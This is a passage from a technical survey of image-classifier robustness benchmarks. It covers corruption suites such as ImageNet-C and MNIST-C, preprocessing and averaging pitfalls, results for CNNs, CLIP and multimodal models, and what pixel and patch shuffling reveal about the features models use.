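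Enlarging has the opposite effect. Testers who run a CIFAR-10 picture through a network built for ImageNet often enlarge it from 32 to 224 pixels. A blur applied with a radius of 2 pixels before enlarging has a radius of 14 afterwards. If testers apply the same blur after enlarging, its radius covers less than a third of an original pixel, so it hardly changes the picture.

Resizing a picture after shuffling its pixels changes both the kind of corruption and its strength. When a picture shrinks to half its width and height, each new pixel averages four old ones. If 10% of the old pixels were displaced beforehand, about 34% of the new pixels contain at least one displaced pixel, usually at a quarter of its original strength. Shuffling after the resize leaves 10% of the pixels displaced at full strength.

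The program then normalizes the image by subtracting the training set's average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation, so that a typical pixel is near zero. Blur, pixelation and shuffling give the same result before or after this step, apart from rounding, clipping and how borders are handled, but changing brightness does not. Suppose the training average is 124. Multiplying a dark pixel of 62 by 1.5 before normalization raises it to 93. Multiplying it by 1.5 after normalization moves it further from the average, which is equivalent to lowering it to 31. This increases contrast, because bright pixels get brighter and dark ones get darker.

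Lehmann and colleagues corrupt the raw pixels before normalization. They argue that a model in real use can normalize only with the training set's statistics, so the mismatch created by a darker or noisier picture is part of the shift. Some programs instead normalize each picture by its own average and standard deviation. This cancels a brightness factor almost completely, except where pixels have been clipped, so the model would look immune to brightness changes without having learned to handle them.

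Siahkali and colleagues alter normalized pixels and don't clip the results, so their images can contain values darker than black or brighter than white, which a classifier could never receive from an image file.

### Stored files or images altered in memory

ImageNet-C's pictures are JPEG files, so a blurred picture in the test is also slightly compressed. Researchers can instead corrupt the images in memory and pass them directly to the model. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compares the two methods on Inception v3, a convolutional network, and finds the stored files clearly harder. For contrast at level 4, accuracy is 30.7% in memory and 16.2% on the files. For defocus blur, averaged over the five levels, accuracy falls from 40.3% in memory to 31.1% on the files, while the gap for zoom blur is only 1.5 points. The paper attributes the difference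 to compression artifacts.

Compression can change which model scores higher. When light fog is applied in memory, the ordinary network scores 67.3% and a version trained on noisy pictures scores 65.1%, but on the compressed, stored files the ordinary network scores 61.3% and the other 62.9%. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore treats the in-memory and stored versions of a corruption as separate tests. CIFAR-10-C doesn't have this problem because Hendrycks and Dietterich released it as uncompressed arrays of pixel values.

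Storing the transformed images lets everyone test on the same pixels. A lossless format such as PNG does this without adding compression artifacts.

### How to average

Dividing by a baseline's error rate gives more weight to corruptions on which the baseline makes fewer errors. AlexNet makes far fewer errors on brightness than on impulse noise, so a one-point improvement on brightness lowers mCE 1.6 times as much as one on impulse noise. The effect is stronger when the baseline is a good model, because it makes few errors on easy corruptions.

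*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) contains a clear case on CIFAR-10-C. The paper compares an ordinary network with one trained on adversarial images and uses the ordinary network as the baseline. The adversarially trained network has the higher average accuracy, 81% against 77%, and yet the worse mCE, 108% against 100%. Two of the corruptions explain most of the puzzle:

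| Corruption | Ordinary network's error | Adversarially trained network's error | Change in points | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 43.2% | 19.8% | −23.4 | 0.46 |
| Fog | 10.0% | 27.4% | +17.3 | 2.73 |

The gain on glass blur is larger than the loss on fog in percentage points, but when the errors are expressed as ratios, fog adds 1.73 to the sum and glass blur subtracts only 0.54. A corruption error can't fall below zero, but it can become very large when the baseline makes few mistakes. Both averages are valid, but plain accuracy counts every mistake equally, while mCE gives a doubling of errors the same weight on any corruption.

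The choice of baseline also makes scores from different papers hard to compare. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) gives the same ResNet-50 two scores, 0.753 and 1.00. The first uses the stored files, with AlexNet as the baseline. The second uses 12 corruptions without the extra compression, with the ResNet-50 itself as the baseline.

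The score also depends on which corruptions are included. Lopes and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on pictures with Gaussian noise, and it scored 0.898 on the 12 corruptions. Without the three noise corruptions it scored 0.991, so nearly all of the gain came from those three.

Smaller decisions also change the score. In the invented example above, dividing the errors at each level and then averaging the five ratios gives 0.68 instead of 0.70. Leaving out level 5 gives 0.65. Fischer and Alemi (2020) handle these choices sensibly in *CEB Improves Model Robustness* by reporting the plain average error next to mCE, noting that slightly different versions of ImageNet-C are in use, and naming the source of their AlexNet numbers.

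### When the corruption changes the right answer

A corruption benchmark relies on the original label still being correct after the image is transformed, which depends on the task. Lehmann and colleagues add synthetic clouds to satellite images for scene classification, but not for any task that labels every pixel, because in one of their datasets, CloudSEN12, the model has to find the clouds.

Scoring such a test anyway would favor the worse model. Suppose real cloud covers 20% of a picture and the tester paints synthetic cloud over a random half of it without updating the labels. A perfect cloud detector also marks the new cloud, so it disagrees with the labels on 40% of the picture and scores 60%, while a detector that marks everything as clear scores 80%.

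Simple operations can also make a label wrong. Darkening is a bad test for a model that tells day from night, and blur is a bad test for one that finds out-of-focus photographs. A corruption can also be too strong. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C, the highest severity, because the object is often no longer visible. *Know What You do not Know* (2025), a test of vision-language models, keeps defocus blur but drops zoom and motion blur because they may change the picture's meaning. Motion blur may well make a still object look as if it is moving, which matters more when a model answers questions about a scene than when it names an object.

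### MNIST-C, a suite for one small dataset

Some ImageNet-C corruptions don't suit handwritten digits. Changing the saturation, for example, has little effect on a gray image. Mu and Gilmer (2019) therefore built a separate suite, *MNIST-C*, by selecting 15 of 31 candidate corruptions. Each corruption had to lower the accuracy of current models, leave the digit readable, be something that could plausibly happen, and differ from the others. To judge whether corruptions differed enough, they compared model performance as well as appearance, and avoided groups of corruptions on which models performed similarly.

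Seven of the 15 corruptions in MNIST-C are modified from ImageNet-C: shot noise, impulse noise, glass blur, motion blur, brightness, fog and spatter. Four others shear, scale, rotate or shift the digit. The remaining four add a zigzag line, add a dotted line, invert a vertical stripe, or replace the digit with its outlines. Mu and Gilmer left another 16 corruptions out of the benchmark, including pixelation and Gaussian blur, but released the code for them. Of the four AugLy operations, only brightness is in the standard suite.

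Mu and Gilmer tuned the severity of each corruption separately until it exposed weaknesses in convolutional networks, while checking by eye that the digits stayed readable. Siahkali and colleagues point out that the released dataset, MNIST-C, has only one severity per corruption, so it contains 15 altered copies of the test set, compared with 75 in ImageNet-C. They had to run the MNIST-C code to get five levels of shot noise. One severity is enough to compare models, but not to tell whether a model fails gradually or suddenly as the corruption gets worse.

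In Mu and Gilmer's tests, a simple convolutional network classified 99.22% of the clean digits correctly and 91.21% of the corrupted ones. Its error rate rose from 0.78% to 8.79%, a factor of 11. Three adversarially trained networks made 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors as the simple one. Earlier research had found that one such defense works by applying a cutoff to pixel values near the middle of the scale. This removes small changes because nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white. Fog or a large change in brightness can push the background across that cutoff.

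Results on small images may also not apply to larger ones. In the 2018 version of their paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich reported that results on corrupted 32 × 32 images didn't predict robustness on larger images.

### A recipe for a four-operation AugLy suite

1. Check that none of the four operations changes the correct answer for the task.
2. Resize and crop the test pictures to the model's input size once, and save these clean copies as PNG files. If the models need different sizes, choose one common size for the alterations and state it.
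3. Choose five strengths for each operation on each dataset, by a method that makes the shifts comparable. Brightness needs two series, one with factors above 1 and one below, so there are 25 conditions in all.
4. Apply one operation at a time to the raw pixels, before normalization, with p = 1. For shuffling, use a base number plus the picture's index as the seed.
5. Look at a sample from every condition, and drop any strength at which people can no longer name the object.
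6. Save the altered pictures as PNG files, and record the settings, the seeds and the versions of AugLy and Pillow. For CIFAR-10 this makes 250,000 files.
7. Keep a few other operations aside for tuning, and don't train on the four in the test. If a model has seen any of them in training, say so next to its score.
8. Run every model on the same files and publish the clean error and all 25 corrupted errors. Average within each series first. Report shuffling separately, since it has no everyday cause.
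9. To calculate corruption errors, run a named baseline model on these same files. AlexNet's published errors belong to ImageNet-C's pictures and can't serve as the denominator here.

Comparing two models picture by picture makes it easier to tell whether a small difference in their scores is due to chance. If, out of 10,000 pictures, only model A is right on 120 and only model B is right on 80, their scores differ by 0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about √(120 + 80) / 10,000, or 0.14 points. Treating the two scores as independent samples at 90% accuracy would give a standard error of 0.42 points, and the difference would look like chance.

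## How much accuracy do classifiers lose, and on which transformations?

Most classifiers lose little accuracy when brightness changes but a lot when images are blurred or pixelated. On the ImageNet-C files, ResNet-50 loses an average of about 8 percentage points to brightness, 31 to pixelation, and between 37 and 50 to each of the four blurs. Newer models lose less, but strong blur and strong pixelation are still among the alterations that reduce their accuracy most.

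### AugLy's own test

To demonstrate their library, AugLy, Papakipos and Bitton tested three ImageNet classifiers on pictures altered with it. The first two, VGG16 and ResNet-152, are convolutional networks from 2014 and 2015. The third, EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student), is from 2019. It has about eight times as many parameters as ResNet-152 and was also trained on some 300 million photographs without human labels.

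Papakipos and Bitton drew 250 pictures from ImageNet's validation set and 250 from ImageNet V2, a newer test set that other researchers had collected in case models had overfit the old one. For each transformation, they measured how much top-5 accuracy changed from its value on the unaltered pictures. They tested each transformation at one strength, chosen by eye.

The transformations fall into four groups: spatial changes such as rotation, color changes such as brightness, overlays such as emoji, and pixel-level changes such as blur, random noise and pixelation. VGG16 and ResNet-152 were vulnerable to all four groups. EfficientNet-L2 was much more robust to most transformations, but its accuracy dropped more under blur and random noise. The results on ImageNet V2 followed the same pattern.

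Pixelation's effect on EfficientNet-L2 is less clear. Papakipos and Bitton don't list pixelation among the model's exceptions, but a few lines later they describe all three models as vulnerable to it. Pixelation presumably affected EfficientNet-L2 less than blur did.

Their explanation is that models resist the kinds of changes included in their training. They say EfficientNet-L2 was trained with rotation, brightness, contrast and blacked-out rectangles, which resemble overlays, while none of the three models was trained on blur, noise or pixelation. In a small experiment in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), transformers tuned on blurred pictures improved on blur and hardly changed on noise, which fits this explanation. But EfficientNet-L2 also differs from the other two models in size and amount of training data, so comparing the three can't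 show which difference caused the result. The workshop version of Papakipos and Bitton's paper overstates the result by treating it as validation of the idea that training on altered data improves robustness.

The AugLy paper includes pixel shuffling in its timing comparison, where it is the slowest image function at 1.6 seconds per picture. The paper's discussion of the accuracy results doesn't mention shuffling, so AugLy's best-known evaluation doesn't show how much accuracy classifiers lose on shuffled images.

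A sample of 250 pictures also makes the results less precise. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. The estimated drop in accuracy can be somewhat more precise, because the same pictures are tested before and after the transformation. Suppose a blur makes a model misclassify 30 pictures it had classified correctly, and correctly classify 5 it had misclassified. Accuracy then falls by 10 points with a standard error of 2.3, so the true drop is probably between 5.5 and 14.5 points.

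Papakipos and Bitton found similar drops for EfficientNet-L2 on ImageNet and ImageNet V2, and saw no sign of overfitting. But with samples this small, they could easily have missed a difference of 4 or 5 points, because two drops of that size on separate samples must differ by more than about 6 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

The broad pattern is more reliable than any single result in the charts. Two older models did worse on every kind of transformation in two separate samples, which is unlikely to be due to sampling error. EfficientNet-L2's weakness on blur and noise also recurred in the second sample. The exact order of transformations with similar drops is much less certain.

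A lighter blur or a larger emoji could have changed which group looked worst, and testing more pictures wouldn't fix that. Top-5 accuracy also hides some of the damage, because a model that mistakes a blurred husky for a malamute is still counted as correct if "husky" is among its five best guesses.

### ImageNet-C in 2019

With ImageNet-C's 50,000 pictures per condition, the standard error is at most 0.2 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich published corruption errors for seven convolutional networks, along with AlexNet's actual error rates. Multiplying the two gives each network's average accuracy over the five levels:

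| Transformation | AlexNet accuracy | VGG-19 accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy | VGG-19 corruption error | ResNet-50 corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 72% | 76% | – | – |
| Brightness | 44% | 62% | 68% | 68 | 57 |
| Pixelation | 28% | 27% | 45% | 102 | 77 |
| Motion blur | 21% | 29% | 39% | 90 | 78 |
| Defocus blur | 18% | 27% | 39% | 89 | 75 |
| Zoom blur | 20% | 28% | 36% | 90 | 80 |
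| Glass blur | 17% | 19% | 26% | 98 | 89 |

ResNet-50 makes 43% fewer mistakes than AlexNet on brightened images but only 11% fewer on glass-blurred images. For Gaussian blur, the kind in AugLy, the paper gives only AlexNet's error, 78.7%, which is almost the same as AlexNet's error for motion blur.

Some of the differences between rows come from the chosen settings, which the corruption errors allow for only to some extent.

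VGG-19's pixelation score is the oddest in the table. VGG-19 mislabels 27.6% of clean pictures, far fewer than AlexNet's 43.5%, but about 73% of pixelated ones, slightly more than AlexNet. The smaller VGG-11 does worse still, with a corruption error of 107. VGG networks use very small filters, which might respond strongly to the sharp edges between blocks, but the filters can't be the whole reason. Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested VGG-19 with batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network. This version has the same filters but mislabels about 61% of pixelated pictures. Batch normalization lowered the error on clean pictures by only 1.8 points.

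Clean accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to performance on one particular corruption, even between two versions of the same network.

### Did robustness improve from AlexNet to ResNet?

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. They based this on relative mCE, which subtracts a model's error on clean images from its error on corrupted ones. ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet.

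ResNet-50's relative scores vary widely around that average. It loses far fewer points than AlexNet on brightness (62%), slightly fewer on defocus blur (97%), and more on pixelation (111%) and glass blur (126%).

The conclusion also depends on measuring the loss by subtraction. AlexNet gets only 56.5% of the clean pictures right, so it has fewer correct answers to lose. If accuracy on the corrupted pictures is instead divided by clean accuracy, ResNet-50 is more robust than AlexNet on every row of the table. Under defocus blur, AlexNet keeps 32% of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 keeps 51%. The shares are 50% and 59% under pixelation, and 31% and 35% under glass blur. VGG-19 still does badly on pixelation, where it keeps only 37%.

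Subtraction and division are both valid ways to measure lost accuracy. Subtracting a model's accuracy on corrupted images from its accuracy on clean ones shows how many extra mistakes to expect when, for example, a camera goes out of focus. Dividing the corrupted accuracy by the clean accuracy shows what share of its accuracy the model keeps.

Some networks available in 2019 did show progress. ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50 with many parallel branches, has nearly the same clean error (22.9% against ResNet-50's 23.9%) but a relative mCE of 88.6%. The larger ResNeXt-101 reaches 80.1%. DenseNet-121, in which each layer also receives the output of earlier ones, makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean pictures but fewer on corrupted ones.

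Hendrycks and Dietterich had less success with denoising the pictures first, which raised ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 82.1%. They suspect that the denoising program removed fine detail from pictures that had no noise, slightly blurring them.

Much smaller changes can also alter a prediction. In ImageNet-P's brightness sequences, ResNet-50's prediction changes in about 3% of pairs of neighboring frames, or nearly once per 31-frame sequence. The rate for motion blur is about 6%.

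### People and networks

Hendrycks and Dietterich called the supposedly superhuman classifiers of the time "decidedly subhuman", based on earlier experiments rather than tests of their own on people. In one of these experiments, from 2017, Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam found that people recognized pictures altered with Gaussian noise or blur better than convolutional networks did. According to Hendrycks and Dietterich, people kept this advantage even after the networks were trained further on noise or blur.

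Robert Geirhos and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2018. People and three networks, including VGG-19 and ResNet-152, sorted pictures into 16 broad categories under twelve kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise. People were more robust than the networks on nearly all the distortions, even though they saw each picture for only a fifth of a second.

However, the 2018 result differs from Dodge and Karam's on the effect of extra training. Networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion but did very badly on others. Even switching from one kind of noise to another made them fail. The two studies used different tasks and training methods, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but people's advantage clearly depends on whether the network was trained on the distortion.

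By 2021 people had mostly lost their general advantage over models. Geirhos and colleagues collected 85,120 answers from 90 people and compared them with those of a wide range of models, including vision transformers and CLIP. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the altered image sets. People again saw each image only briefly, and they may do better with ten seconds to study a blurred photograph.

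The models still made mistakes on different pictures than people did. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that Geirhos and colleagues had already seen this in 2017 with noisy and warped images. A model that is as accurate as people may therefore fail where a person wouldn't expect it to, and someone who checks its work by looking for "hard" pictures may overlook its mistakes.

### CLIP and other recent image models

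Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested two large vision transformers on nine kinds of image alteration in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*. One was a CLIP model used without training on the labeled images. The other was DINOv2, which Meta trained on 142 million unlabeled pictures, with a one-layer classifier on top. The table gives the average accuracy loss, in percentage points, over a range of strengths on ImageNet and Food101 (photographs of 101 dishes).

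| Alteration | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 68.4% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| Brightness | −2.1 | −0.9 | −3.6 | −3.3 |
| Gaussian noise | −2.4 | −0.9 | −5.4 | −4.4 |
| Defocus blur | −8.3 | −4.4 | −10.3 | −7.1 |
| Glass blur | −9.4 | −3.7 | −9.1 | −6.8 |

Liu and colleagues chose their own ranges of transformation strength, so the difference between these small losses and ResNet-50's much larger ones isn't a direct measure of progress. Comparing models within their table is safer. DINOv2 is more accurate than CLIP on clean ImageNet pictures and loses about half as much accuracy to blur, so a more accurate model doesn't have to lose more.

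Defocus blur lowers both models' accuracy on ImageNet by four to five times as many points as brightness does. The ratio for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C was about the same.

On the ImageNet-C files, CLIP's accuracy varies as widely across corruptions as the older networks' did. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a CLIP model's accuracy as 55.0% for brightness, 33.0% for pixelation, between 24% and 27% for defocus, motion and zoom blur, and 15.8% for glass blur. ResNet-50's 2019 results follow nearly the same order, with brightness easiest, pixelation next, the three blurs close together and glass blur last. Both models were tested on the same files, so the order may reflect the strength of each corruption as much as any weakness the models share.

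The paper also tests methods that adjust CLIP's predictions as the test pictures come in. One raises accuracy on pixelated pictures to 38.8%, but its average accuracy over all 15 corruptions is only 0.1 points higher than plain CLIP's.

The effect of Gaussian noise depends heavily on its strength. It lowers CLIP's accuracy by 2.4 points in Liu and colleagues' test, while the CLIP model tested on ImageNet-C classifies only 13.0% of the noisy pictures correctly. Published results can therefore support describing CLIP as either robust to noise or weak on it.

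Part of CLIP's weakness on noise may come from the average and standard deviation it uses to normalize pixel values, according to *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025). CLIP transformers became more robust with the values common for other vision transformers, which became less robust with values like CLIP's.

The type of network matters for blur as well. Liu and colleagues compared CLIP models of similar size by their embeddings, the lists of numbers a model computes to represent a picture. They altered each picture in several ways and measured the radius of the smallest ball containing all the resulting embeddings. The radius was smaller for transformers than for convolutional networks under every alteration, on every dataset. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a separate comparison of 84 CLIP models under ten corruptions, in which the design of the image network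 strongly affected sensitivity to blur.

Model size didn't have a consistent effect in Liu and colleagues' test. Embeddings moved more in the larger CLIP transformer than in the smaller one, but less in the larger DINOv2 model than in its smaller counterpart. For a given model, accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew, so a tester without labels could use the radius to estimate the loss of accuracy.

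Rankings based on embeddings, like those based on accuracy, depend on how strongly each transformation is applied. Dahal, Murad and Rahimi (2025) report in *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP* that noise moved CLIP's embeddings most and that changes in brightness and contrast were among those that moved them least, with blur in between. However, a person would also notice their noise far more, because it had a standard deviation of 44% to 88% of the full brightness scale, while they changed brightness and contrast by at most 20%.

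Severe blur can still greatly reduce a current classifier's accuracy. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026), a model that classifies pictures through human-readable attributes drops from 61% accuracy at motion blur level 1 to 18% at level 5.

### Multimodal language models

Many people now classify pictures by asking a chatbot about them. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested language models that accept images, using 49 kinds of alteration, most of them at three levels. Their main comparison covers nine models from four families, all with downloadable weights and with 4 to 30 billion adjustable values. On 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a general test of image understanding, the models got between 85% and 91% right with clean pictures. At the highest level, the average losses in percentage points were:

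| Alteration | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Molmo2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 6.1 | 13.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
| Zoom blur | 10.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 13.2 |
| Glass blur | 4.1 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Upsampling | 28.6 | 30.6 | 33.5 | 32.1 |

Darkening has little effect by comparison. At its highest level, it lowers the nine models' accuracy by 1.6 points on average, and some milder brightness changes raise it slightly.

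Pixelation has little effect on accuracy until it is severe. InternVL3.5 loses 0.6 points at the low level, 1.6 at the middle level and 13.0 at the highest, while Qwen3-VL loses 0.2, 0.4 and 6.1. Both model families would therefore appear almost unaffected in a benchmark with only mild pixelation.

Upsampling reduces accuracy the most for all nine models. Enlarging a picture doesn't by itself remove detail, so a loss of about 30 points suggests that this operation also discards some detail, as pixelation does. Saxena and colleagues suspect that resizing disturbs the small patches that vision transformers use to build up a picture, but they don't test this.

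They also stress that a low level of glass blur lowers accuracy by 8.1 points on average, far more than the highest level of darkening. This is less paradoxical than they suggest, because the levels only rank settings within one alteration and can't be compared across alterations. Glass blur also does less damage as its level rises, which is stranger. InternVL3.5 loses 9.8 points at the low level, 8.3 at the middle and 7.1 at the highest, and the average loss across all nine models also falls as the level rises. The reversal is so consistent that it probably comes from the settings, since heavier smoothing at the higher levels may hide the displaced pixels.

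The models answer about 41% of the questions correctly with no picture at all, so having the picture adds about 47 points to their accuracy. InternVL3.5's 13-point loss under severe pixelation is more than a quarter of that gain.

Larger models don't reliably lose less accuracy. The InternVL3.5 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters lose 13.0, 12.7 and 13.2 points under severe pixelation. Longer reasoning doesn't help much either. Averaged over all the alterations, two Qwen3-VL models lose about 1.9 and 2.5 points when they answer directly, and the versions that reason first lose about 1.8 and 3.0.

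On MMMU-Pro, a set of harder questions from university subjects, the pictures add only about 12 points to accuracy, so altering them can do less damage. One small Qwen model scored higher on 74% of the alterations than on the unaltered pictures. Saxena and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model hardly uses the pictures. Chance may also have played a part, because the clean score comes from 532 questions and has a standard error of 2 points. If that score happened to be low, nearly every alteration would look like an improvement.

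*Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) reports similar results for another multimodal model on GQA, a test with questions about everyday photographs. The unmodified model scores 59.3% and 59.8% at the first two levels of Gaussian blur and 55.3% at the third. Its accuracy does not fall in this way on underexposed pictures, where it scores between 59.6% and 61.3%. On overexposed pictures, accuracy rises from 56.8% at the first level to 60.5% at the third, which is more likely to be chance or a quirk of the test than a benefit of overexposure.

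## What does shuffling reveal about the features a classifier uses?

Shuffling can show how much a classifier depends on where things are in the picture, because it scrambles the pixels without changing their values. Brightness, blur and pixelation change the values but leave everything roughly in place.

A full pixel shuffle preserves only the image's mix of colors, so a classifier can only guess from that mix. If accuracy falls from 80% to 2% under this test, that drop does not indicate a fault in the model. Shuffling is more informative when it moves a small share of the pixels or large pieces of the image.

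### Moving pixels and moving tiles

Pixel shuffling moves single pixels. Patch shuffling cuts the image into square tiles and rearranges them, leaving each tile intact.

Patch shuffling can move more pixels than pixel shuffling does and still separate fewer neighbors. In an image 224 pixels wide, each row contains 223 pairs of adjacent pixels. Patch shuffling with 32-pixel tiles moves almost every pixel but separates only 6 of those pairs, or 2.7%, because the rest lie inside a tile. With 8-pixel tiles, the share is 12%. Pixel shuffling with a factor of 0.1 leaves 90% of the pixels in place but separates 19% of the pairs, because a pair survives only if both pixels stay.

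Small filters suffer even more. A 3 × 3 filter looks at nine pixels, and if f is the shuffle factor, the chance that all nine are in place is (1 − f)⁹. That is 39% at a factor of 0.1, 4% at 0.3 and 0.2% at 0.5. Edges and fine texture therefore go first, while large shapes last longer. If m is the average of the whole image, the expected value at position p after shuffling is

(1 − f) · x(p) + f · m

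A shuffling factor of 0.5 halves the contrast between a bright object and its background and adds speckle, which a person can average away by stepping back. At low factors, pixel shuffling acts much like impulse noise, which sets scattered pixel values to the minimum or maximum. Shuffled pixels usually stand out less because their colors come from the image.

Patch shuffling preserves texture but breaks up shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured this on 800 ImageNet pictures with two scores that equal 1 for an unaltered image. The texture score reflects local variation and fine detail, and the shape score reflects how well the edges match those in the original. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid of tiles left the texture score at 1.00 and cut the shape score to 0.18. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, AugLy's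 default, cut the texture score to 0.35 and the shape score only to 0.66.

The shuffling experiments described below move tiles or scramble the pixels within tiles. None scatters a chosen fraction of pixels across the whole image, as AugLy does, so results on noise are the closest guide to how light pixel shuffling would affect a classifier.

### A classifier that ignores arrangement

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that can't use the overall shape of an object. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1 × 1 filters replace most of the 3 × 3 ones, so that each output depends on a small square of the image. For every square, the network computes the evidence for each of the 1,000 classes, and then it averages:

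evidence(class) = average over all squares of e(square, class)

The average is the same wherever the squares are. The name comes from "bag of words", a way of classifying documents by counting their words and ignoring their order.

BagNets reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy with squares 17 pixels wide, about the same as AlexNet, and 87.6% with squares 33 pixels wide. A model can therefore classify most ImageNet images correctly without using information about how an object's parts fit together. Some of the evidence comes from outside the object. The squares that count most toward "tench", a large fish, often show fingers against a greenish background, because people who catch a tench often pose for photos holding it.

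Brendel and Bethge then asked whether ordinary networks work in a similar way. They scrambled ImageNet pictures so that the local features stayed but the layout didn't. VGG-16's accuracy (evidently top-5) fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, though people find such pictures much harder to recognize. The scrambling algorithm generated new images instead of moving tiles. It matched them to the originals using statistics from inside VGG-16 itself, which makes VGG-16's high score less surprising. The algorithm doesn't work with ResNet or DenseNet, so the test can't compare them.

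A second experiment avoids this problem. Brendel and Bethge masked squares of the image one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the effects of masking each square add up exactly to the effect of masking them all, if the squares are far enough apart. In VGG-16 they nearly added up once the squares were more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper networks combined distant parts of the image more. So VGG-16 behaves more like a bag of local features than later networks do.

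A BagNet ignores the order of its squares, but patch shuffling can still lower its accuracy. If a tester cuts a 224-pixel image into a 4 × 4 grid, only a quarter of the possible 33-pixel squares lie within a single tile. The others cross a boundary between tiles, so their contents change when the tiles move. A drop in accuracy under patch shuffling therefore doesn't prove that a model was using the shape of the whole object.

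### Trained models on shuffled tiles

Vision transformers are more robust to patch shuffling than convolutional networks. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) tested this by shuffling ImageNet pictures on grids of various sizes, and found it held for DeiT, a family of transformers that divide each image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches. A transformer learns the layout of an image from a position code attached to each patch. A model trained without these codes still classified images reasonably well, and was more robust to shuffling than the model that had them.

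Accuracy peaked when the shuffle grid was 14 × 14, the same as the transformers' patch grid. Each patch then reaches the model intact, with only its position code wrong. Part of the transformers' advantage therefore comes from the shuffled tiles lining up with their patches.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, report that a transformer with 16-pixel patches scored 84.1% on clean ImageNet pictures and 57.8% with shuffled 32-pixel tiles, each holding four whole patches. With 24-pixel tiles, which cut through the patches, it scored 32.9%, against 9.2% for a comparable convolutional network. The 24-pixel tiles are also smaller, so misalignment explains only part of the transformer's drop between the two tile sizes. A tester who compares transformers with different patch sizes should try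 several tile sizes, because a single size may favor the model whose patches fit the tiles.

Local structure can matter far more than layout. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) uses the same grid to test both, moving intact tiles to disrupt layout and scrambling the pixels within each tile to disrupt local structure. The table shows accuracy on STL-10, a set of 96-pixel photographs in ten classes. The first two models learned from labels. The other two, DINO and MoCo-v3, learned by contrastive training, which teaches a network without labels to give similar embeddings to differently altered copies of the same picture.

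| Alteration | ViT | DeiT | DINO | MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 98.6% | 98.9% | 97.9% |
| 24-pixel tiles moved | 89.0% | 92.9% | 95.3% | 91.2% |
| Pixels scrambled inside 24-pixel tiles | 46.0% | 45.6% | 52.4% | 47.7% |
| 4-pixel tiles moved | 43.7% | 47.0% | 50.4% | 48.9% |
| Pixels scrambled inside 4-pixel tiles | 70.9% | 73.2% | 80.0% | 74.9% |

Rearranging sixteen large tiles lowers these models' accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Scrambling the contents of each tile lowers it by 46 to 53 points, even though each region keeps its place and colors.

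The experiment rearranged every picture in the same way. Each model labeled a picture by finding the most similar labeled examples, which had probably been rearranged that way too. A suite that shuffles each picture with its own seed would be harder.

The paper concludes that contrastive models are generally more robust to such changes. The ResNet-50 results clearly support this, with supervised models losing about 40% of their accuracy and contrastive ones 33% to 37%, averaged over five datasets and six alterations (two of them brightness changes). Among the transformers in the table, DINO does best throughout, but DeiT, which was trained on labels, beats MoCo-v3 when the large tiles are shuffled.

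### People, texture and local shape

Burgert and colleagues gave people and networks the same shuffled pictures. Twenty participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. The pictures were 224 pixels wide, so the tiles were about 75 pixels wide on a 3 × 3 grid and 37 on a 6 × 6 grid. A third alteration smoothed away texture while keeping strong edges. The table shows how much of its clean accuracy each kept:

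| | Tiles on a 3 × 3 grid | Tiles on a 6 × 6 grid | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% |

People do well even with 36 shuffled tiles, so shuffling at this strength is still a fair test of recognition. The two ResNet-50 rows have the same architecture, so the rise in the middle figure from 28% to 62% comes from training alone. ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional network, does as well as the plain transformer.

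The scoring rule was strict on the models, which had to give the right category a probability above 50%. If the most probable category counts as the answer, ConvNeXtV2 keeps 75%, almost the same as people, and the basic ResNet-50 keeps 36%.

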